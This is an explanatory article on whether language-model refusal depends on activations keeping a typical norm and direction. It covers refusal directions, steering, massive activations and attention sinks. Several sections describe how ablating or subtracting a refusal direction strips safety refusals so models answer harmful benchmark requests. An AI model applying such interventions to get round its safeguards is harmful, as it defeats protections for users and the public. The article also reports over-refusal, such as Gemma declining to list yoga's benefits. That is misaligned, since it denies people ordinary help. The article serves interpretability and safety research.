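# Whether refusal in language models depends on activations staying within their usual range of norm and direction

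## What activations, norms, directions and refusal are

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, after each one, computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers turn the model into a chat assistant by training it further, and part of that training teaches it to decline harmful requests, a behaviour called refusal.

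A language model's activations are the vectors of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record and change these vectors while the model runs, and some changes make it answer requests it would otherwise have declined. Many of these changes also give activations a length (norm) or direction that ordinary text rarely produces. One possible explanation is that refusal works only while activations stay within their usual range. A related idea is that refusal relies on anisotropy, the uneven spread of activations. A few coordinates hold much larger values than the rest (outlier dimensions), and a few tokens, usually the first, have extreme values in a few coordinates (massive activations) or receive much of the attention (attention sinks). Whether either idea is right depends a good deal on what "usual range" means, and it could mean at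 least four things.

### The residual stream and the blocks that read it

Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of a token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Each block reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by learned matrices, then adds its result back. For the study of refusal, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It has a few hundred coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

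A layer contains two blocks, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, write out the standard arrangement, where $x$ is the activation that enters the layer:

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$$

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer runs several attention heads side by side, and each head turns every token's normalized activation into a query, a key and a value by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the key's length in coordinates, gives a score. Softmax then converts the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into weights:

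$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values with these weights, and another matrix maps the average back into the residual stream. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head must assign its full weight even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks.

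The MLP works on one token at a time. In models built like Meta's Llama, such as those in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), it has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\,]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and sends large negative ones close to zero, so the first product acts as a set of gates on the second. This makes the MLP nonlinear. Adding a vector to the stream can therefore open or close gates that have little to do with the concept the vector was supposed to represent.

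Both blocks receive their input through RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich proposed it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) as a cheaper version of layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use it, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). For an activation with $d$ coordinates and a learned weight vector $g$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

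The two-coordinate activation (3, 4) has a root mean square of $\sqrt{12.5}$, about 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13) before the learned weights apply. The activation (30, 40) gives the same result, because its root mean square is also ten times larger. A block therefore receives the activation's direction at a standard length, with some coordinates then stretched and others shrunk by $g$. But the residual stream itself keeps its original length, so a block's output changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

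### Norm, direction, projection and cosine

The norm of an activation $h$ is its length, $\|h\| = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$. Dividing $h$ by its norm gives a unit vector $u$ that keeps only the direction, so $h = \|h\|\,u$. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) bases its analysis on this split.

Often a researcher cares about one particular direction, given by a unit vector $\hat r$. The projection of $h$ on $\hat r$ is the dot product $\langle h, \hat r\rangle$, which measures how far the activation extends along $\hat r$. The cosine similarity is the projection divided by the norm. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (aligned) and depends only on the angle. With $\hat r = (1, 0)$ and a starting activation of (3, 4), the quantities behave like this:

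| Activation | Norm | Projection on $\hat r$ | Cosine with $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the starting point | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| (6, 8), after doubling | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| (7, 4), after adding $4\hat r$ | 8.06 | 7 | 0.87 |
| (4.34, 2.48), after rotation at the original norm | 5 | 4.34 | 0.87 |
| (0, 4), after removing the part along $\hat r$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the activation doubles the projection but leaves the cosine unchanged, and the next RMSNorm cancels the change. Adding a vector changes both the norm and the angle. Aparin and Gaintseva object to the usual practice of describing such an intervention by a single strength, because the same strength changes the norm and the angle by different amounts depending on the activation. The rotated activation in the fourth row has the same angle as the one in the third row but keeps its original norm, so comparing the two rows isolates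 the effect of the norm.

### Refusal as a trained behaviour and as a score

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to refuse. Developers treated each request as either safe or unsafe and taught the model to answer safe requests in full and decline unsafe ones outright. Training had a supervised stage, in which the model imitated good example responses, and a reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded it for refusing correctly. With GPT-5, OpenAI began grading responses instead of classifying requests. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A general answer that leaves out dangerous detail can therefore earn a high reward, as can a refusal that offers useful alternatives.

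Experiments on activations tend to keep the older view of refusal as a yes-or-no choice. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) measure the compliance rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that a second language model judges unsafe. They take their requests from JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which measures how often a model can be brought to answer 100 harmful requests in ten categories and pairs each with a benign request on the same topic. SORRY-Bench (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model fulfils 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary (such as how to "kill time") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

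Scoring rules for refusal differ, which matters when activations are disturbed strongly enough to damage the model's output. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilment only if it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request. They count everything else as refusal, which would include gibberish. Korznikov and colleagues likewise class incoherent text as safe. A score based on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" would instead class gibberish as a failure to refuse.

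### Finding a direction and intervening on it

That phrase-matching score comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who also set the pattern for much of the later work. They find a refusal direction by difference-in-means. For a given layer and token position, they average the activations over a set of harmful prompts, average them again over a set of harmless prompts, and subtract:

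$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

If the harmful average were (5, 3) and the harmless one (2, 3), $r$ would be (3, 0) and $\hat r$ would be the direction (1, 0) from the table above. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts, and took activations from the formatting tokens that follow the user's request, where the model is about to begin its response. The harmful prompts came from safety datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Any consistent difference in style between those collections will also contribute to $r$, so researchers can't show that the direction represents refusal with this method alone and have to intervene on the model.

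Activation steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding a refusal direction while the model processes harmless requests tests whether the direction can produce refusal. Because activation norms vary between models and layers, Korznikov and colleagues express the strength as $\alpha = c\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average activation norm at the layer and $c$ is the relative steering strength. They tried values of $c$ from 0.75 to 2, which are large. At $c = 1$, adding a vector perpendicular to an activation of average norm turns the activation by 45 degrees and increases its norm by 41 percent. At $c = 2$, the activation turns by 63 degrees and its norm more than doubles.

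Directional ablation goes the other way and removes the component along a direction:

$$h' = h - \langle h, \hat r\rangle\,\hat r$$

Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token, which stops the model from representing the direction anywhere in the residual stream. If the model then stops refusing, refusal depended on the component along $\hat r$. Their finding that one direction can control refusal rests on both tests.

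### Four meanings of "in range"

In the simplest sense, an activation is in range if its norm, or length, is close to what ordinary inputs produce at the same layer, for example within a couple of standard deviations of the average. This condition is easy to check and satisfy because it doesn't depend on direction. The rotated activation in the table has a typical norm, and so would one pointing in the exact opposite direction to anything the model had computed.

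A second meaning looks at the projection on one chosen direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use it for a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. Their method, activation capping, updates an activation as follows, with $v$ the direction and $\tau$ a threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

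With $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 4$, the activation (3, 4) becomes (4, 4), while (7, 4) doesn't change. Despite its name, the cap sets only a minimum on the projection onto $v$, and it doesn't constrain any other direction. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections over a large sample in which the models played both the default assistant and other roles, so "typical" here means typical of that sample. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on English do not carry over to other languages.

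A stricter test requires every coordinate to fall within its own typical interval. Separate intervals are sensible when some coordinates are routinely far larger than others. The test must tolerate some values outside their intervals, though. If each interval runs from the coordinate's 1st to its 99th percentile, an ordinary activation with 4,096 coordinates will have about 82 outside on average. The test also misses unusual combinations of values. If two coordinates always rise and fall together in ordinary text, an activation with one high and the other low, each within its interval, would pass on both and still be unlike anything the model normally computes.

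Under the fourth and strictest meaning, an activation is in range only if some prompt produces it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study this version in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so prompts can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space of activations. The paper proves that steering with a difference-in-means vector almost surely lands on a point that no prompt produces. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. For the kind of smooth function involved, the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, so the proof only needs one set of weights for which it is not zero. The theorem is a very coarse tool for explaining refusal because it is about exact equality. An activation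 that differs from a reachable one by a billionth is out of range, just like one that is twice too long.

An activation that fails any of these tests is off-distribution in that sense, and it may well pass the others.

### Necessary and sufficient

The claim that refusal depends on activations being in range could mean that being in range is necessary for refusal or that it is sufficient. If it is necessary, the model's activations are in range whenever it refuses, so pushing them out should stop it from refusing. A model that kept refusing with its activations far outside the range would be a counterexample. If it is sufficient, the model refuses whenever a request is harmful and its activations are in range, so a counterexample would be a harmful request that it answers while its activations are in range. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. For example, if refusal collapses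 when an experiment pushes activations out of range, that doesn't show whether holding them in range would have made the model refuse harmful requests.

If "in range" means that some prompt produces the activation, both claims are easily refuted. Adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse with activations that, by the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, no prompt produces. And any harmful request that succeeds as plain text has activations that a prompt produces. The claims are worth testing mainly under the three looser meanings, and in a graded form, because one exception refutes a strict "whenever". The graded version of necessity is that the compliance rate rises as activations move away from their typical values. Even a clear rise would not show that leaving the usual range causes compliance. An intervention that lengthens an activation usually also changes its direction, and may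 shrink the refusal component relative to the other components, which could by itself explain the compliance.

Arditi and colleagues also use the words "necessary and sufficient", but they apply them to the refusal direction. They claim that removing it prevents refusal and adding it causes refusal. That could be true even if every ablated activation had an ordinary norm and an ordinary value in every coordinate.

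## Why a few dimensions and tokens dominate activation space

A value that is normal for one coordinate or token can be far outside the usual range for another. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.2. But two coordinates of the first token have values near 2,500 and −1,500, regardless of the text. No single threshold for "too large" can therefore work for all coordinates, nor can one typical norm work for all tokens.

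### Measuring anisotropy

If activations pointed in all directions equally often, the average cosine similarity between activations from unrelated words would be 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. It was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it stayed around 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then climbed, until in the last layer any two words had almost the same direction. A second measure in the same study stacks many activations into a matrix and computes the share of variance along the strongest direction,

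$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, largest first. Both measures approach 1 as activations line up.

Ethayarajh pictured the activations as filling a narrow cone, and suspected that processing words in context produces the cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a more mundane source. They split the cosine into one term per coordinate,

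$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a model of the same generation as GPT-2, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99 percent of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer that kind of coordinate averaged 180, while all the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

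A high cosine with the average activation is weak evidence that an activation is in range, because a single large coordinate can produce it. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, of which one is always 100 and the rest are random with a typical size of 1. Two unrelated activations then have a cosine of about 10,000/14,095, or 0.71, although they agree on only one coordinate. An intervention that replaced the other 4,095 coordinates with unrelated values of the same typical size would also leave a cosine of about 0.71 with the original.

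Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the large coordinates determine which pairs of tokens look similar, since a coordinate that is large but constant would raise every cosine without changing the ranking much. When they removed the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer and recomputed the similarities, the new values explained only 2.8 percent of the variance in the old ones. To correct for this, they standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation before comparing tokens. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that changed the model's predictions most.

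### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, encountered large coordinates while trying to store numbers in 8 bits to save memory. A few huge values force a scale so coarse that ordinary values lose precision. The paper counts a coordinate as an outlier if it reaches a size of 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and 6 percent of tokens. In models with 6.7 billion parameters, a text contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. Setting those six to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000 percent, while removing six random coordinates raised it by about 0.1 percent.

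Massive activations are much rarer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a single coordinate of one token whose size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. Llama 2 7B had at most four among the roughly 40,000 numbers in each plotted example. They were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Mistral AI's Mixtral, they also occurred on words like "and" and "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues also found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B version, using criteria based on those of Dettmers and colleagues. None of these dimensions contained the massive activations, which occur on too few tokens to meet the criteria.

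Attention sinks are defined by attention weights, so a token could in principle be one without any unusual activation coordinate. One criterion in the survey by Su and colleagues compares the total attention a token receives with the average over tokens. They report that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of attention heads.

| | What is extreme | Where | A common criterion |
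|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | One coordinate across many tokens | A handful of coordinates | At least 6 in 25% of layers and 6% of tokens |
| Massive activation | One coordinate of one token | The first token, sometimes punctuation | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median |
| Attention sink | The attention a token receives | Usually the same tokens | Total attention above a large multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times |

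### How a massive activation forms

The most detailed measurements come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the activation of the first token across layers. Through layer 6, its norm is about the same as that of other tokens. In layer 7, it grows several hundredfold. This happens with inputs of 10 tokens and of more than 1,000, and with both arithmetic problems and open-ended prose. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the pattern can't be explained by every input beginning with the same token.

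The growth begins in the RMSNorm before layer 7's MLP. After RMSNorm, one token's vector can be longer than another's only if its values are concentrated on coordinates with large learned weights. Shi and colleagues found that, in layer 7, the first token had much more of its squared length on these coordinates than other tokens did.

The MLP then does most of the amplifying. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how this happens in Llama 2 7B. For the tokens concerned, the SiLU function in the MLP leaves its inputs nearly unchanged, so the MLP multiplies two linear functions of the same vector and its output is quadratic. For the few coordinates that become massive, one direction dominates the quadratic form. With $x$ the normalized input (length $\sqrt{d}$, treating the learned weights as part of the next matrix), $s$ the unit vector for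 that direction and $\theta$ the angle between them, coordinate $k$ of the output is approximately

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

A token whose cosine similarity with $s$ is 0.5 gets an output 100 times as large as a token whose cosine similarity is 0.05. The massive coordinates share almost the same $s$ and differ only in their gains $\lambda_k$, so they rise together and keep fixed ratios.

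The first token lines up with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. All of its attention weight goes to its own value vector, so each attention block acts on it as a fixed linear map. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98 percent of the items developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks develop them for a similar reason, because early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

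After that, the large values stay in the residual stream. Later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, until one or a few blocks near the end cancel the large values by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the large values enter at the fourth of 64 blocks and disappear at the 62nd. In Qwen3-8B, they enter at block 14, which is the MLP of layer 7, the layer that Shi and colleagues identify.

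Every attention block first normalizes the activation. In Llama 2 7B, a massive token's two large coordinates average 2,557 and −1,507, which makes the root mean square over all 4,096 coordinates about 46. Dividing by it turns the two large coordinates into about 55 and −32 and shrinks an ordinary 0.2 to 0.004. Almost nothing specific to the token survives, so its key vector is nearly the same in every text. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this constant key better than they match each other's keys. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw mostly negative scores between ordinary tokens and slightly positive ones for the massive tokens. Softmax turns such a gap into a large difference in weight. For example, a single score of 1 against a hundred scores of −5 receives 80 percent of the attention.

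In Qwen3-4B, the strong attention sink appears in layer 8, directly after the MLP in layer 7 amplifies the first token's activation. Shi and colleagues also see some concentration of attention in layer 7 itself. The massive activation can't have caused this, because attention runs before the MLP within a layer. They attribute this earlier concentration to a direction that the first token's activation had already settled into, which the MLP then amplifies.

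Shi and colleagues removed the RMSNorm and the MLP from layer 7, one at a time. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. Without the MLP, large values appeared in the middle layers and then faded. The same kind of jump occurs in layer 2 of Mistral 7B, layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B, among others, but it may not be universal. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found sudden jumps in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but a gradual build-up over many layers in Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma models. Shi and colleagues did not examine any of the models with a gradual build-up.

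### What they are for

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether models depend on massive activations by changing them at the layer where they first appear in Llama 2 7B. Setting them to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left accuracy at 69 percent. Both interventions erase any information these activations carry about the current text, but only zeroing, which takes them out of their usual range, damages performance.

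Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) restates the supporting observation that the sink tokens' contribution to an attention head's output is nearly identical for every token that receives it. Sun, Chen and colleagues also trained models with an explicit extra key and value in each attention head, and those models did not develop massive activations.

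Other researchers see a sink as a way for a head to do nothing, because the head's attention weights must sum to one and putting them on a token with a constant, uninformative value is harmless. This is similar to the bias explanation, since an explicit extra key also gives a head somewhere to put weight it doesn't need.

A third position is that massive activations are a by-product of pre-norm, the standard design that normalizes the input to each block but doesn't limit what the block adds to the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio here is the share of attention heads with a sink on the first token.

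| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard pre-norm) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| A second RMSNorm on each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A bounded function (DynamicTanh) in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Attention gates computed from the current activation | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Attention gates with fixed values | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
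| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The second and third rows have sinks with weak massive activations. The last row has far fewer sinks, but values ten times larger than normal. The two phenomena usually occur together, but neither requires the other. The gate results favour the do-nothing explanation, because sinks almost vanish when a head can scale down its own output depending on the input, but hardly change when the gate can't respond to the input. Training only on late positions probably reduces sinks because sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text, which is most useful when the model must also predict from short contexts.

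Cutting each head from 128 dimensions to 8 also reduced the sink ratio from 46 to 4 percent, which fits the idea that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key distinct from the others. The form of the MLP matters less than the analysis of Llama 2 might suggest. Models with a purely linear MLP, or with attention blocks only, still developed peaks of 600 to 700, built up over several layers.

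*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that these large values serve a function and aren't just a by-product. Vemula's models have two residual streams, a scratch stream that blocks can overwrite and a protected stream that alone produces the output. In models with 160 and 290 million weights, a large coordinate concentrated on the first token appeared in the protected stream too. This is evidence against the idea that massive activations exist only because one stream has to serve as both scratch space and output. Penalizing writes to the protected stream made the large coordinate more persistent.

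This doesn't show that models need the feature. Vemula also trained an ordinary single-stream model with normalized queries and keys. In the 290-million-parameter version, the largest coordinate shrank from 28 to 7 times the median and was no longer concentrated on the first token, while perplexity stayed about the same. The plain baseline is also odd, because its dominant coordinate was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it looks more like an outlier dimension than a massive activation.

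Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate what a new model could be trained without from what a finished model relies on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that new models can be trained without massive activations and reach the same perplexity. Removing them from an existing model is harder. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest coordinates of the first token in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy on PIQA, a test with two answer options, fell from 80 percent to 49, which is chance. Masking random coordinates of that token was nearly as harmful, while masking those with the largest RMSNorm weights did not cause this damage but shifted some safety scores. Adding attention gates is harmless when done from the start of training, but adding them during fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 54 to 49 percent. Studies of refusal use finished models,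 so they have to assume that the model relies on these values, whatever their origin.

### How large the values get in open models

Chen and colleagues passed 5,000 texts through 27 open models from eight families and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each model. These peaks ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Model size explains little of this variation. Larger models usually have larger peaks than smaller ones in the same family, but the differences between families are much greater. Peaks in Alibaba's models rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, while peaks in Google's models rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

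Of the 24 models in the main comparison, 20 met Sun, Chen and colleagues' criterion for massive activations. Three of the four exceptions were Qwen3.5 models with small values throughout. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a peak of 7,968, but the median coordinate of the same token was 13.9, so its peak-to-median ratio of 574 was too low. For later blocks, this ratio matters more than the peak because RMSNorm cancels the overall scale.

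Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLPs, had much lower activation peaks than conventional models. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 1,512, compared with 35,328 for the conventional Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues compared only two such pairs, and the models in a pair may also differ in other aspects of training.

Developers add refusal after the initial training, so the comparison between base models and their instruction-tuned versions bears most directly on it. In three sizes of Qwen2.5, tuning left the high plateau in the middle layers essentially unchanged and mostly reduced peaks in the late layers. The overall peak fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the 32-billion-parameter model but barely changed in the 7-billion-parameter one. The extreme values are therefore mostly in place before a model learns to refuse. Refusal could still come to rely on them during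 later training, but measuring their size can't show whether it does.

### How training produces them

Which coordinates become massive depends largely on chance during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, an open research model, with different random seeds. No coordinate was in the sink token's top three in more than one run. In the run studied most closely, the final top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Other large coordinates then faded, and between steps 16,000 and 143,000 the top three's share of the token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent. The three coordinates also compensate for one another. At step 16,000, ablating any one of them lowered the attention on the sink by at most 0.015, but ablating all three lowered it by 0.08. An experiment that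 disables one large coordinate and finds little change may therefore underestimate the effect of the group.

Why such large values develop at all may have to do with gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights in training. When many later tokens attend to one token, their gradients pile up there. McClendon and colleagues build on an account by Yihong Chen, Zhouchen Lin and Quanming Yao, in which a long activation protects against this. If $y$ is the output of RMSNorm for input $x$, and $\nabla_x$ and $\nabla_y$ are the gradients at the two points, then

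$$\|\nabla_x\| \le \frac{\max_i |g_i| \cdot \|\nabla_y\|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

A token with a root mean square ten times larger has a bound on its gradient ten times lower. McClendon and colleagues checked this in a model with 51 million weights by ablating large coordinates one at a time. The gradient rose as the root mean square fell, and their product stayed nearly constant. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent, so in that small model the large coordinates provide the protection collectively.

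The bound explains why values grow but not why they stop growing. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, seems to limit this growth. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak value scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient, so four times the decay roughly halved the peak. Without decay, the values did not peak within the observed period. Similarly, in the much larger models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, switching weight decay off raised the largest value from 3,818 to 12,275. The optimizer also matters. In Pythia, the raw gradients that maintain the large coordinates are about a hundred times too weak to counteract the decay. AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which makes small, persistent gradients strong enough.

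The effect of longer training is less clear. In Ling-mini, another open model, Chen and colleagues saw the peak rise from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled their training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the peak fell by half and sinks became more common. McClendon and colleagues found that large coordinates tend to rise and later decline, so the two results could reflect different stages of that pattern, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

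## Where refusal is represented inside a model

Massive activations are nearly the same in every text, so they can't by themselves distinguish a request that a model refuses from one that it answers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction in the residual stream distinguishes them. Most later studies follow the same experimental pattern but revise that conclusion.

### The single-direction study

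Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Chat models wrap each request in a template of formatting tokens. For each model, the researchers computed one difference-in-means vector for each combination of layer and template token after the request, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidate directions.

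To compare the candidates cheaply, the researchers looked only at the first token of the reply. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so the total probability $P$ of those opening tokens approximates the chance of a refusal. The score is its log-odds,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is 0 when the probability is 50 percent. Using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, they picked the direction whose ablation lowered the score on harmful prompts the most. Adding the direction also had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above 0, and ablating it had to leave predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They considered only the first 80 percent of layers, because a direction close to the output might merely stop the model from producing the word "I".

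The depth of the chosen direction ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B, with a median slightly past the middle. In nine models the best token was the last one before the reply, and in three others (Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models) it was the marker that ends the user's turn.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Ablating the direction greatly reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

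The strength of the effect varied by model. In Llama 3 8B, adding the direction raised the average score on harmless validation prompts to 7.7, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 99.9 percent. In Llama 3 70B, the average was only 0.13, a probability of about 53 percent, so the evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal is much weaker for that model.

With the direction ablated, Llama 2 7B complied with 80 percent of 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful test requests, when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, it complied with 23 percent. Qwen 7B, also ablated, complied with 75 to 79 percent with or without its own system prompt, and giving it the Llama 2 prompt made little difference. Llama 2 can therefore still refuse most harmful requests without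 the direction if its instructions ask for caution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the direction is strictly necessary.

Average scores on most standard tests of general ability fell by less than 1 percent, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48 to 42 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1 to 6 points. Many of its questions are about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and answering them truthfully means challenging the question, so a drop is plausible if the direction also contributes to that kind of reply.

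The most useful comparison for the question of usual ranges is between ablation and subtraction. Arditi and colleagues also subtracted the full difference-in-means vector at one layer, which reduced refusal about as much as ablation did but damaged ordinary text prediction more. On text that Llama 3 8B had written, the prediction loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction. Their explanation is that subtraction moves activations from harmful prompts to where harmless ones normally lie but pushes harmless activations well beyond that region, while ablation removes only the component each activation has along the vector.

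If this is right, a model can stop refusing harmful requests while their activations have projections on the refusal direction similar to those of ordinary harmless requests. That is evidence against staying in range being sufficient for refusal, at least when "in range" refers only to this projection. However, ablation always sets the projection to 0, which may not be the typical value for harmless requests. This is one reason to describe refusal as an affine function with its own reference point.

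### Different reasons for refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know what their direction represents. It could stand for refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name. Comparing refusals that have different causes is one way to narrow this down.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of eleven categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The categories included requests involving crime or hate speech, requests that exceed the model's abilities, treat it as a human or leave out necessary information, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to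 one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

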